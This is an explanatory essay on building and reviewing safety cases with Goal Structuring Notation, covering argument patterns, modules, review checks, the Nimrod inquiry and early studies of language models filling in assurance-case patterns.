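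In step 5, the author writes one goal for each entry on the two lists. The hazard strategy produces these:

- "Hazard of 'Operator Hands Trapped by Press Plunger' is sufficiently mitigated"
- "Hazard of 'Operator Hands Trapped by Press Drive Machinery' is sufficiently mitigated"
- "Hazard of 'Operator Upper Body Trapped by Press Drive Machinery' is sufficiently mitigated"

The compliance strategy produces three more, in which PES stands for programmable electronic system and IEC 61508 is an international standard for such systems:

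- "Press is compliant with UK HSE Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations"
- "Press is compliant with UK Enactment of Machinery Directive"
- "PES element of press design is compliant with IEC 61508"

An author might skip the intermediate goals and place "Motor / Clutch / Drive Belts surrounded with safety cage" directly under the top goal. The Working Group calls this gap a leap of faith. The reader cannot see why the cage would make the whole press safe, and it would not, because the plunger could still crush a hand. With those goals in place, the cage supports only the claim about hands in the drive machinery, and somebody still has to deal with the plunger.

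The example follows that claim about the drive machinery down to step 6. Two goals support the claim, the one about the cage and "Press operation will (safely) halt if safety cage tampered with". The second still needs an argument. The first has a goal supporting it, "Design of press provides adequate protection features", which the solution "Inspection Report" supports.

Authors can also cite evidence too early. The Working Group gives the example of citing "Plant design" as the solution for a goal about defence in depth, which leaves the reader to search the whole design for the features that matter. It recommends that the goal directly above a solution state exactly what the evidence shows, and that the solution cite the relevant section of a document.

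By this measure, the last step of the press example is weak. Its lowest goal is vaguer than the goal about the cage that it supports and omits what the inspector found, and the solution cites an entire report. A goal such as "The inspector found no gap in the cage wide enough for a hand", with a page reference, would be more useful.

### When the evidence falls short

An author working from the top down can finish most of an argument before finding that the evidence for a low-level claim is missing or insufficient. The Working Group advises looking for more evidence first. If there is none, the author has to weaken the claim until the evidence supports it, then go back up the diagram to check which higher claims also need weakening.

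Suppose the press inspector examined the cage around the clutch and belts but could not see behind the motor. If nobody can repeat the inspection, the author has to limit the goal to the clutch and belts. The claim about hands in the drive machinery no longer follows, so it needs a limit too. The top goal might become that the press is acceptably safe as long as nobody reaches behind the motor. The factory may well refuse the press on those terms and ask for a better cage. If the author left the higher goals unchanged, that would hide the problem from the people able to fix it.

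### Errors of drafting

The Working Group also lists errors that its members have seen in real goal structures, without claiming the list is complete. One of the most common is the "essay in the box", in which an author packs a summary of the argument into a single element. For example, a goal for the press might read, "The cage meets the regulations, passed inspection in March, keeps hands away from the belts and stops the press if anyone removes it." If one inspection report were placed under this goal, the diagram would appear to support all four claims, though the report might support only one. More than one verb in a goal is a good sign that the author should split it.

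Misuse of context can also hide a gap. In one of the Working Group's examples, the goal is a failure rate below one in a million per year, and the author attaches the system's fault tree as a context. But the fault tree is evidence for the figure, so it should be a solution. As a context, it looks like background reading, so a reviewer may not ask whether it is correct.

In another example, the context for the same goal reads "System has no common mode failures". The Working Group would make this an assumption, which at least shows the reader that nothing supports it. For a system with two lanes, it should usually be a goal supported by evidence.

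Other errors come from ambiguities in ordinary English. The Working Group finds at least five readings of "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", partly because it is unclear whether the claim concerns the requirements or the work of developing them. If a light must "flash momentarily", a British reader will take this to mean briefly and an American reader will take it to mean soon. Words such as "appropriate", "timely" and "normal" mean little until the author says how to check them.

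A word can also change meaning between goals in the diagram. If "software" means every program in the system in the top goal but only the application software in a lower one, the argument leaves out the operating system, even though each goal looks reasonable by itself.

### Working up from existing evidence

Some projects have evidence before anyone has planned an argument. Engineers may have finished their tests and analyses without expecting to need a safety case, or they may have to improve an old one. For these projects, the Working Group adapts Kelly's top-down method to work upward from the evidence. The safety case author takes an item of evidence, asks what it shows, and writes that as a goal. The author then looks for a higher goal that several of these goals support together, describes the strategy that connects them, and adds any context. After checking back down the structure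 for gaps, the author connects it to a goal that the safety case already needs.

The worked example begins with a fault tree analysis of an unnamed hazard. The analysis's conclusions support the goal that the hazardous failure rate is 1E-5 per hour, or one failure in 100,000 hours. Its introduction supports a second goal, that the analysts followed the company's standard. These two goals support a higher one, that the system meets its failure rate requirement, and the author adds the requirements specification as context.

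The fault tree may also contain assumptions that the argument needs, such as how many hours a year the system runs. At 2,000 hours, the system would fail about 0.02 times a year, and at 6,000 hours about 0.06 times, so it would meet a requirement of no more than 0.05 failures a year only at the lower usage. The check back down might reveal other gaps, such as a lack of evidence that the analysts were competent or that the failures have no common cause.

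The main danger of working upwards is that the author argues for whatever the available evidence supports. An author who starts from the files is unlikely to come across a hazard that nobody analysed, because the files contain no report on it. Weak evidence can also produce reassuring claims. The Working Group's example includes the goal "No catastrophic single failures have been identified", which would be just as true if the analysts had hardly looked.

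The Working Group warns authors not to give in to pressure to claim more than their evidence supports, and recommends the bottom-up method only to people with experience of GSN. It also expects the result to be part of a larger argument built from the top down. In the example, the fault tree is beneath a goal about meeting the requirements for each hazard, which is next to a separate goal that all relevant hazards are identified. The second goal is the better protection against a missing analysis, because the author needs it even if the files contain no evidence for it.

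### Growing the argument with the design

Teams that leave the safety case until last are the most likely to work upwards from old reports. The three designs of the Sellafield plant show the possible consequences, but Kelly also describes less visible problems. Teams that start late have to argue for the design they receive. They may have to rely on a calculation that a failure is improbable, when an earlier design change could have given them a more convincing argument from a specific safety feature. They may also have lost the reasons for earlier decisions, which designers can record most accurately at the time.

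Kelly therefore recommends writing the safety case in stages as the design develops. He takes his main example from the Ministry of Defence's 1997 standard for safety-related software, which asked for three versions:

| Version | When the developer issues it | What the argument contains |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | After defining and reviewing the system requirements | The main safety objectives, the approach to arguing for them and the kinds of evidence expected |
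| Interim | After the initial design and early validation | The same argument, revised to fit the more detailed design |
| Operational | Just before the system enters service | Full evidence from the system as the developer built and tested it |

Other industries choose different stages. The Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a safety case before loading its first fuel, another before generating power, and another before supplying the national grid.

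Kelly says the purpose of a preliminary safety case, written before there is a detailed design to analyse, is to agree on what later versions will have to show. By this stage, the developer should have a safety plan, an initial list of hazards, rough estimates of their risk and targets for failure rates. The hazards and estimates may change, but the regulator can already say, if only informally, whether the proposed form of argument would be acceptable, which is much cheaper to learn before anybody has built the system.

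Kelly's example is a new braking system for a car. The preliminary argument has three strands: the design deals with the hazards, it complies with the applicable standards, and it is safer than existing brakes. The hazard strand separates hazards the new design introduces from those existing brakes already have, because they are likely to need different evidence. The comparison strand relies on new features such as emergency brake assist. Drawing the argument this early shows that the team has not yet decided which existing brakes to compare the new ones with. An engineer can settle that in an afternoon at the start, but settling it later could be awkward if the team has already spent months testing against the wrong baseline.

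Kelly, Bate and colleagues make a similar point in *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, using an example from aerospace. They describe phased safety cases as an increasingly common way to manage the risk that a system will not be certified. *Turning Up the HEAT on Safety Case Construction*, by Chinneck, Pumfrey and Kelly, describes a project to replace a helicopter's mechanical flight controls with fly-by-wire, in which electrical signals carry the pilot's commands. The project team used GSN for the preliminary safety case because they expected goal structures to be easy to build and clear to review.

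The argument for starting early is persuasive, but little published evidence supports it. Kelly relies mainly on the Sellafield case and on industry experience, and he notes that few practitioners are willing to publicise their failures.

### Reviewing the argument

A phased safety case gives reviewers several chances to find a problem while it is still easy to fix. Kelly set out a review procedure in a 2007 paper for the *Workshop on Assurance Cases for Security* at DSN, an annual conference on dependable computing, and the Working Group has since adapted it for the standard. The review stages run from easy to difficult, and a reviewer who finds serious problems at one stage should usually stop and send the argument back. If the review continues, the argument may look weak only because its author has explained it badly.

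The reviewer first tries to understand the argument by identifying its claims, strategies, context and evidence. With a prose safety case, this step alone can take several rounds of comments, and the Working Group compares it to "industrial archaeology". It should take much less effort with GSN.

After that, the reviewer checks the structure for circular reasoning, unsupported claims and unconnected evidence. Software can do some of this checking. In the press example, a program could report that the goal about halting the machine has nothing beneath it.

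The reviewer then asks whether the author has explained enough for someone else to judge the argument. For the press, the reviewer should ask for the actual list of operating hazards at this point.

Only then does the reviewer ask whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion. The Working Group suggests six things to look at, each of which could reveal a weakness in the press argument:

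| What to examine | Question for the reviewer | Possible weakness in the press argument |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do the premises cover the whole conclusion? | All three hazards involve trapping, and none involves a part flying off |
| Dependency | Are separate strands really independent? | The hazard and compliance strands rely on the same inspection |
| Definition | Is the claim too narrow or too loose? | The claim applies only when one operator is present |
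| Directness | Does the evidence address the claim itself? | The maker's quality procedures are the only evidence for the cage |
| Relevance | Does the evidence concern this system? | The inspector examined an earlier model |
| Robustness | Would a small change in the evidence overturn the conclusion? | The press stops barely fast enough to meet its limit |

A specific criticism, such as "The hazards do not cover ejected parts", is more useful to the author than a general one, such as "insufficient argument", because it shows what to fix.

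The reviewer also has to look for facts that the author left out. Some contradict a claim directly, which the Working Group calls rebuttal. An accident report about a hand trapped behind the cage would rebut the claim that the cage prevents this. Other facts are consistent with the premises but show that the conclusion doesn't follow from them, which the Working Group calls undercutting. For example, the cage might be exactly as the inspector described it, but mechanics might remove it every month to change the belts.

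Finding such facts takes knowledge of presses and factories, which skill with GSN cannot replace. It also takes judgement, because a determined reviewer can always imagine some fact that would undercut an inductive step. A reviewer who insisted on an answer to every such fact would be asking for a deductive proof, which the author cannot give.

Finally, the reviewer audits the evidence. The reviewer checks that the inspection report exists and supports the goal above it, then considers whether to trust it. A report deserves less confidence if it is full of small errors or if its writer lacked the right experience. If a software tool produced the results, the reviewer needs some reason to think the tool works.

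Ideally, the regulator or customer takes part from the early stages. At that point they can usually give at most what the Working Group calls a "non-negative" response, meaning that they see no serious flaw so far. If they cannot take part, the developer can ask colleagues who did not write the argument to act as the approving authority and say what they find unconvincing. The Working Group thinks this is well worth doing, because the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince that it is safe.

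## Reusing arguments and dividing them into modules

Engineers rarely write a safety case from scratch. If a firm has had an argument accepted for one braking system, its engineers will probably adapt it for the next. In their 1998 paper on patterns, Kelly and McDermid observed that engineers often did this by cutting and pasting text between documents, and they described six problems with it. Engineers may not realise that a suitable argument already exists. Managers cannot plan around reuse that happens by chance. Teams argue the same point in needlessly different ways, and the firm has no way to record what its best authors have learned. When an argument proves faulty, nobody knows which other safety cases contain copies of it. The most dangerous problem is probably that a copied argument may depend on an assumption that was true of the old system but is false of the new one.

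### Borrowing design patterns from software

Software designers had faced a similar problem and borrowed an idea from architecture. The architect Christopher Alexander had studied why people enjoy some buildings and streets more than others, and tried to turn the reasons into principles others could use. Kelly and McDermid give an example in his style. A successful courtyard has a route through it, something to look at from the seats and an opening that lets in light. People have no reason to go into a courtyard with one entrance, solid walls on the other three sides and nothing to look at. Software designers added a standard form for documenting each pattern, including its purpose and the conditions in which it applies.

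Kelly and McDermid wanted to reuse parts of arguments, not whole safety cases, and to offer guidance that engineers could adapt. To guard against unsuitable reuse, they also wanted every reusable argument to come with a record of where it applied. They drew the arguments in GSN because a recurring argument is hard to recognise without a clear way to represent it.

A pattern is an ordinary goal structure with a few extra symbols:

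| Symbol | Position | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Solid ball | On a link | Multiplicity: the author repeats the link, and whatever it leads to, for each item of some kind, such as each hazard |
| Hollow ball | On a link | Option: the author may leave out the link and the argument below it |
| Solid diamond | Where a link divides | Choice: the author picks from the alternatives below, and a label such as "1 of 3" gives the number |
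| Small triangle | Beneath an element | Uninstantiated: the element contains a placeholder, in curly brackets, for the author to replace |

One of Kelly and McDermid's examples uses most of these. Its top goal is "{System X} is Safe", and a solid ball means the author must write a goal for each of the system's safety-related functions. Functions that are safe separately may be dangerous together, so the pattern also gives the author a choice between arguing that the functions are independent and arguing that their interactions cause no hazards.

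A pattern includes a written description as well as a drawing. The Assurance Case Working Group asks for the description to cover twelve topics: name, intent, motivation, structure, participants (the role of each element), collaboration (how the elements work together), applicability, consequences (the work that remains), implementation, examples, known uses and related patterns.

Kelly's February 1997 pattern for arguing that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" shows why the description matters. It divides hazards into three classes. The developer must eliminate intolerable risks or bring them down to a lower class, reduce tolerable ones until further reduction would cost too much, and show that the rest are negligible. Kelly warns in the description that the class definitions must cover every level of risk. Suppose a project counts anything above one accident in 1,000 years as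 intolerable, anything between one in 10,000 and one in a million as tolerable, and anything below that as negligible. A hazard expected once in 5,000 years would belong to no class. The author could support all three branches of the argument without addressing that hazard, and the drawing would not show the gap.

### One pattern, two hazards

Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, which York published later, begins with a pattern that addresses a system's hazards one at a time. Its top goal is "{software Y} is acceptably safe to operate within {system Z}". The Working Group adapts the pattern and applies it to software that controls an engine's fuel. The two hazards are fuel starvation, in which fuel does not reach the engine, and fuel exhaustion, in which no fuel is left.

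| Hazard | Functions through which the software might contribute |
|---|---|
| Fuel starvation | Managing fuel distribution, the fuel pump and the cut-off valve |
| Fuel exhaustion | Monitoring the fuel and managing fuel jettison |

The author first puts the names of the software and the system into the top goal and the goal below it, which claims that the software's contribution to the system's hazards is acceptable. A solid ball then means that each of the two hazards needs its own goal. Another means that each way the software might contribute to a hazard needs a goal, so there are three under fuel starvation and two under fuel exhaustion. Each hazard also needs a goal claiming that the engineers have identified these contributions completely and correctly. The resulting argument has eleven goals, and the five about individual contributions still need evidence or further argument.

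The pattern also assumes that "All system hazards have been correctly identified". Hawkins and Kelly accept this assumption only if the argument for the whole system demonstrates it.

When an argument repeats the same structure many times, the Working Group allows the author to deliver the pattern with a table of values instead of drawing every branch. This saves pages, but an empty cell may mean either that nothing belongs there or that the author forgot to fill it in. Drawing every branch can also introduce errors, even in a small example that experts prepared for a standard. In the Working Group's version of the fuel argument, one goal refers to "Fuel Control software Y" because somebody left part of the placeholder behind, though the slip is harmless.

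### The York catalogue in use

Kelly's original patterns covered unconnected parts of an argument and did not deal specifically with software. A later York researcher, Rob Weaver, designed software patterns that joined together, but Hawkins and Kelly thought they concentrated too much on known failures and left little room for new kinds of design. Their own catalogue has five patterns, which link into a single argument and follow the software through successive tiers, such as its requirements, architecture, detailed design and code. At each tier the author argues that:

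- the software meets its safety requirements;
- those requirements suit this tier and follow from the tier above;
- the design work at this tier has not introduced hazardous errors;
- the engineers have worked out what could go wrong at this tier and dealt with it.

For each safety requirement, the author can cite evidence at the current tier, carry the requirement down to the next one, or do both.

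Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, tried the patterns on two industrial systems. The first was the Wildcat, a prototype driverless off-road vehicle built by BAE Systems. It navigates by GPS, and when it loses the signal it estimates its position from motion sensors. The error in that estimate can grow without limit, for example in a long tunnel, and the vehicle can then hit an obstacle that its planned route avoided.

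One of the vehicle's safety requirements was to keep to its last good path until the GPS signal returned. The requirement did not name a hazard or specify whether hardware or software was responsible. Using the pattern requires stating how the software could contribute to a named hazard, so the researchers had to rewrite the requirement. They defined the hazard as a collision with a stationary object and the software's contribution as failing to plan a safe path without GPS. Their more detailed requirements included stopping the vehicle if it had no signal for 30 seconds.

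The second system was aircraft software in which a safety monitor checks critical commands and blocks any that would breach a set of safety properties. The engineers had written these properties in Z, a mathematical specification language. System tests checked the software's behaviour directly against the properties, but unit tests checked small pieces of code only against their own design. If a designer had misread a safety property, the code could pass every unit test and still breach it. The patterns require evidence about the properties at every tier, so using them exposed this gap early in development. It also showed that nobody had planned to look for new hazardous failures below the level of the architecture.

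These findings are useful, but the study cannot show how much the patterns contributed to them. Hawkins and Kelly helped write both the catalogue and the evaluation. No second team worked on the same systems without patterns, so a careful reviewer working from scratch might have found the same gaps. The researchers who worked on the vehicle had never used the patterns and had little experience of safety cases. They found the patterns fairly easy to apply after some initial confusion, though their argument covered only part of one hazard. Hawkins and colleagues ask for clearer guidance on filling in the patterns, especially for large safety cases.

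### Filling in patterns by algorithm

Software can fill in a pattern from a table if the pattern is precise enough. Denney and Pai (2015) set out to make patterns that precise in *Safety Case Patterns: Theory and Applications*, a NASA report. They attach a minimum and a maximum to every link or choice that can vary in number. They also define loops, which authors had used informally to repeat part of a pattern, as the York catalogue does at each tier. A loop must eventually end so that the argument can reach its evidence.

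Each placeholder also has a type. In one example, the type would define a requirement as something a specification contains and a tool verifies. Software could then reject the name of a tool entered where a requirement belongs.

Denney and Pai's algorithm builds the finished goal structure from a pattern, the value for each placeholder and the number of times to repeat each loop. For the fuel software, it would read the two hazards and five contributions from a table and produce the goals in the right places. They built the algorithm into AdvoCATE, NASA's software for assurance cases, which can also prompt an engineer for the values one at a time.

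They add six patterns of their own. One turns a requirement in ordinary English into a mathematical statement that a program can check. The claim in its main branch is that this statement holds. Two optional goals add the claims that the mathematics correctly represents the original requirement and the part of the system it concerns. Making these goals optional seems risky, since a program can prove a formula that does not mean what the engineer intended.

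An algorithm like this should not leave a placeholder such as "Y" unfilled. But if the table omits a hazard, the argument will omit it too, even though it looks tidy.

Other researchers have extended the approach to product lines, meaning families of similar products with different features. A medical pump with 20 optional features could have as many as 2²⁰ versions, or just over a million, and nobody could write a separate case for each. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, build one case for the entire family. Each part that varies carries a condition, such as "only if the pump has wireless control". For any analysis f, they require a version for the whole family, written f↑, that satisfies

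f↑(**x**)|c = f(**x**|c)

Here **x** is the product family, c is a choice of features, and the vertical bar means "select the product with these features". Analysing the whole family and then selecting one product must give the same result as selecting the product first and analysing it alone.

Murphy and colleagues use templates whose logic a computer can check, and demonstrate the method on a product line of medical devices. One template divides a claim about a range of cases into claims about parts of the range, which must together cover all of it. If engineers claim that a pump is accurate at every flow rate from 0 to 100 millilitres an hour, they can argue separately for 0 to 50 and 50 to 100. If they argue for 0 to 50 and 60 to 100, the argument fails the check because it leaves out the rates between 50 and 60. The check covers only the range that the engineers stated, so it would not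 detect that a nurse might set the pump to 120.

### Drafting arguments with language models

Someone still has to compile the table, usually from design documents and test reports. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could fill in patterns from a description of the system. They used five published assurance cases that people had written from patterns. These covered collision avoidance for drones, an underwater robot, a drug infusion pump, messaging software and a machine-learning system that diagnoses eye disease. They varied the contents of the prompt and ran each version five times. Some versions included the eye-disease case, with its pattern, as a worked example.

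When the prompt contained only a request for an assurance case, the results had little in common with the human versions. On scales where 1 means identical, the highest median score was 0.05 for matching characters and 0.03 for matching sequences of words. Median similarity in vocabulary ranged from 0.04 to 0.23. The models also made basic errors, such as GPT-4 Turbo using the letter S for both strategies and solutions in one case, and GPT-4o using at least six abbreviations for solutions in another.

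The low scores are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because the models had not seen the patterns behind the human cases and a sound argument in different words would also have scored badly. When the prompt included the pattern, the models could produce cases that followed it, but they sometimes misunderstood relationships specific to that pattern and did worse than human experts. Odu and colleagues recommend that people and software share the work. Both models are old as of October 2026, so these errors are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

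In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan re-examined 185 of the cases that GPT-4o wrote for that experiment and 32 from another. They matched the boxes in each machine-written case with those in its human-written counterpart and concluded that GPT-4o reproduced the content of human arguments better than their structure. For the 185 cases, it recovered 75% of the human-written boxes but scored only 0.50 out of 1 on the links between them.

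The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. Their matching can pair boxes that are not very similar, so the 75% depends largely on how many boxes each case contains. The second half also has a problem, because the original data recorded no links for the machine-written cases and Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them afterwards.

Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained classifiers to tell machine-written cases from human ones. The best were right 97% of the time on a test set of 61 machine-written cases and 11 human ones, where always answering "machine" would have been right 85% of the time. The classifiers may also have learned something other than authorship, because 39 of the 46 human cases in the full dataset came from a single drone project that drew its arguments in a different format. Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledge that the classifiers may have detected traces of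 the prompt that created the links. They suggest using such a classifier to flag cases for closer human inspection, not to judge whether an argument is sound.

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses language models to review GSN arguments, and *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) applies them to assurance cases for the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act.

Odu and colleagues print a prompt that shows a danger a better model would not necessarily remove. The pattern in the prompt contains the assumption "All relevant threats have been identified", with no placeholder or other sign that it is unfinished. A model that follows the pattern perfectly will copy this sentence into a system's case even if nobody has studied that system's threats. A comparison with the human version would count the copied sentence as a success.

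### Modules and modular avionics

An argument module lets engineers reuse a finished argument along with its evidence, rather than just the form of the argument, as a pattern does. Integrated modular avionics created a particular need for modules. On older aircraft, each function usually had its own computer, so engineers could argue the safety of each function largely separately. In the modular design, several programs share processors and memory, and engineers can replace or move one program without changing the hardware. If the safety case is one undivided argument, they may have to review all of it after every such change.

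If an aircraft runs six programs and each comes in two versions, there are 64 possible combinations but only 12 program versions to argue for. Each version can have its own module in the safety argument, and another module can contain the argument that the shared hardware and operating system stop the programs from interfering with each other. When engineers replace a program, they replace its module and check the connections to the other modules.

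In modular GSN, an author can support a goal with an away goal, which repeats a claim from another module word for word and names that module. The support for an away goal belongs in its original module, so the author cannot develop it where it appears, except in a contract between modules. According to the Working Group, an author who links to an away goal asserts that the claim supports the goal above it and that both modules make their claims under consistent conditions.

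Every module has an interface, which lists the goals it offers to other modules and the goals for which it needs support. The interface also lists all the contexts and assumptions that apply to each goal, including those inherited from higher in the argument. The rest of the module can stay hidden, so a supplier can offer a claim without revealing the design behind it.

A contract records how the goals of one module support those of another, either in a table or as a small GSN argument. It also allows an author to finish a module before knowing which other module will support it. The Working Group sets out four checks:

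1. Does a goal that one module offers match a goal for which the other needs support?
2. Are the contexts and assumptions of the two goals compatible?
3. Does every element that one module cites from another actually exist there?
4. Is the support sufficient?

### A contract that fails

Suppose the safety case for a chemical plant has two modules. The plant's operator writes one, which needs support for the goal "The shutdown system fails on at most one demand in a million". The supplier of the two-lane shutdown system writes the other, which offers a goal in the same words.

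| | Operator's module | Supplier's module |
|---|---|---|
| Days of operation | Seven days a week | Monday to Friday |
| Inspection of the lanes | Not mentioned | Every working morning, before the plant starts |

The contract passes the first and third checks because the goals match and the supplier's goal exists where the operator says it does. It fails the second because the modules' assumptions about operating conditions differ, so the supplier's claim is not sufficient support. The Working Group gives the same mismatch of days as an example of an invalid contract.

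For example, suppose each lane has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of developing a fault that only an inspection would reveal, and that nothing else can cause a failure. On the supplier's schedule, the plant never runs for more than a day after an inspection, so the chance that both lanes are faulty is at most about one in a million. On the operator's schedule, the plant runs for nearly three days between Friday's inspection and Monday's. By the end of that time, each lane has about a three-in-a-thousand chance of being faulty, so the chance that both are faulty is about nine in a million.

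The supplier's argument is still sound for a plant that closes at weekends. The operator could arrange weekend inspections, close the plant at weekends or ask for lanes that develop faults a third as often.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The second check works in this example because both authors recorded the days of operation. If the supplier had left them out, the contract would show two identical goals and no conflict. The Working Group says it is extremely difficult to decide which contextual information to record for a complex system. Checklists help with familiar errors, such as one module using metric units and the other imperial. It is harder to anticipate that engineers tested a program on a faster or slower processor than the one in the finished product. Such a difference could easily go unnoticed in modular avionics, where the same program may run on several generations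 of hardware. Conditions can also change after delivery, and some researchers propose evaluating contracts while the system operates.

Patterns and modules are still safer than cutting and pasting if authors use them as intended, because they give assumptions a definite place and reviewers know where to look. A firm that records each use of a pattern can also find the affected safety cases if the pattern turns out to be wrong. But mistakes can spread much further than the single safety case damaged by a badly pasted paragraph, since an error in a product-line template could affect a million versions of a pump. A familiar pattern may also get an easier review because regulators have accepted it before, even if that was for a different system.

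As a precaution, the author could mark inherited assumptions as uninstantiated, just as they would a missing hazard name. They could not then deliver the argument until someone replaced "All system hazards have been correctly identified" with a statement about this system and a reference to the analysis behind it. This would use up some of the time that reuse was supposed to save.

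## How confidence and doubt are recorded, and what the Nimrod inquiry criticised

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in the lower fuselage, in an area that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Enemy fire was not involved. The Nimrod's safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

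The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Most of his criticisms of safety cases concern the people who commission, write and check them, but some concern GSN.

### A safety case that missed the fatal hazard

BAE Systems drew up the safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and says it missed the key dangers.

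Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, picked out four features of the Nimrod safety case. The ministry had outsourced it to the aircraft's manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, took part in it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. 40% of the risks were still open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed XV230.

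The safety case was one of seven factors that Haddon-Cave identified, which spanned more than 30 years. Design decisions from the 1960s onwards had put fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s became so familiar that nobody treated them as a warning. The RAF then flew the ageing aircraft harder and repeatedly postponed its retirement, while the ministry went through a reorganisation and budget cuts. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to identify the risk, although it did not cause the fire.

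*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes his stronger conclusion in the Review, that XV230 would not have been lost if the authors had prepared the safety case with proper skill and care. This conclusion is as much a defence of safety cases as a criticism of this one. It is also hypothetical. A better author would probably have noticed fuel next to a hot pipe, but the ministry would still have had to ground the fleet or pay for a change.

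The aircraft was called safe with 40% of its risks unresolved. Tim Kelly had described one way this can happen in a 2008 article, "Are Safety Cases Working?", which Haddon-Cave recommends. An author writes the goal "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites the hazard log as the solution. The author has used every symbol correctly, but the log may list hazards that nobody has dealt with, and a reader who does not open it won't know. Kelly called this trap "the approximation to the truth".

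The Review also listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general. They were too long, used obscure language, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For old aircraft, authors searched through decades of design paperwork and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring its age. Auditors checked whether the developer had followed the process and rarely asked whether the argument was good. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

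### What Haddon-Cave said about GSN

In its complaint about outsourcing, the Review says that consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced piles of paper in back offices, including "outsized Goal Structured Notation charts", and charged large sums for them. Haddon-Cave added two warnings about the notation in his 2017 speech.

Haddon-Cave's first criticism was that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The top goal is that the system is safe, and the author's job is to find support for it, so the author may choose the reasoning to fit the conclusion. He makes a small error in describing the top goal as part of a fault tree analysis. A fault tree has a failure at the top, which is closer to what he wanted safety engineers to think about.

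His second warning was about size. He had seen GSN drawings that were yards long and barely stayed up on the wall, and he thought people found "a false comfort in complexity". This fairly describes how readers behave, but a safety case for a military aircraft is large in any format, and the same argument in prose might fill several binders. The modular notation would let an author divide a huge chart into parts, though somebody would still have to understand how they fit together.

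Haddon-Cave was much more positive about safety cases than about diagrams. His specific comments on GSN in the speech are all cautions. He called safety cases "invaluable" tools when used properly, and the Review recommended that the ministry keep them but rename them "Risk Cases", to make clear that they are about managing risk and do not assume safety. It also recommended that the services write them in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and keep them short and easy to understand.

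People at York had already given similar warnings. In 2007, Ibrahim Habli and Kelly argued that a GSN diagram is only a depiction of a safety case, and compared it to Magritte's painting of a pipe captioned "This is not a pipe". Haddon-Cave quotes their remark that graphical arguments can create "an illusion of truth". Kelly's 2008 article adds that coloured, hyperlinked diagrams dazzle people, and that nobody can judge an argument by counting its boxes. The Review also includes advice from Kelly and John McDermid that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should show where more work is needed.

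### Leveson and confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has criticised safety cases in several papers. Her best-known criticism is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds and overlook evidence against it. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, she also objects that developers write safety cases after finishing the design and treat them as paperwork.

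Kelly's six-step method can be criticised as biased because the author spends most of it looking for support for the safety case's claims. Listing the hazards is an exception, because somebody has to imagine how the system could hurt people. But each hazard then becomes a goal, stated as a claim that the engineers have controlled it, and the author goes back to looking for support.

Writing down a claim does not commit anyone to believing it. A scientist can state a hypothesis and then try hard to refute it. Whether a safety engineer does the same probably depends more on the employer than on the notation. The Nimrod Review found that military safety cases tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted, and a consultant working for that customer would have felt the same pressure if they had used prose or a table instead.

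Habli and colleagues argue that some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers produce them only at the end of a project. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

### Separating confidence from safety

One response to oversized charts is to move material out of the main argument. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues observe in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011) that people writing safety arguments tend to include anything that might bear on safety. For example, an argument that an engineer has fixed a hazard sits beside an argument that the engineer was well qualified. The first is about the system, while the second is about how far to trust the first. Mixing them makes the diagram longer and its gaps harder to see.

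Hawkins and colleagues therefore divide the case into two arguments. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system, its parts and their properties, and each claim must have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. A separate confidence argument explains why the reader should believe the safety argument. Assurance claim points, drawn on the diagram as small labelled black squares, connect the two.

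An assurance claim point can go on three kinds of link:

| What the author is asserting | Where the square goes | What the confidence argument has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| These subclaims are enough to support the claim | Between the goal and its strategy or subgoals | Would controlling every listed hazard make the device safe? |
| This context is the right one | On the link to the context | Does this hazard list apply to this device and its users? |
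| This evidence supports the claim | On the link to the solution | Was this kind of stress test suitable, and did the testers follow the procedure? |

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. Software tests can have many. The testers may have tried too few cases or tested the wrong version, or something may have corrupted the results before anyone analysed them. The confidence argument for each square has to give reasons to believe the assertion, show that the engineers have looked for deficits, and explain why the remaining ones are acceptable. A deficit may be acceptable because evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or because the safety argument would survive if the assertion were wrong.

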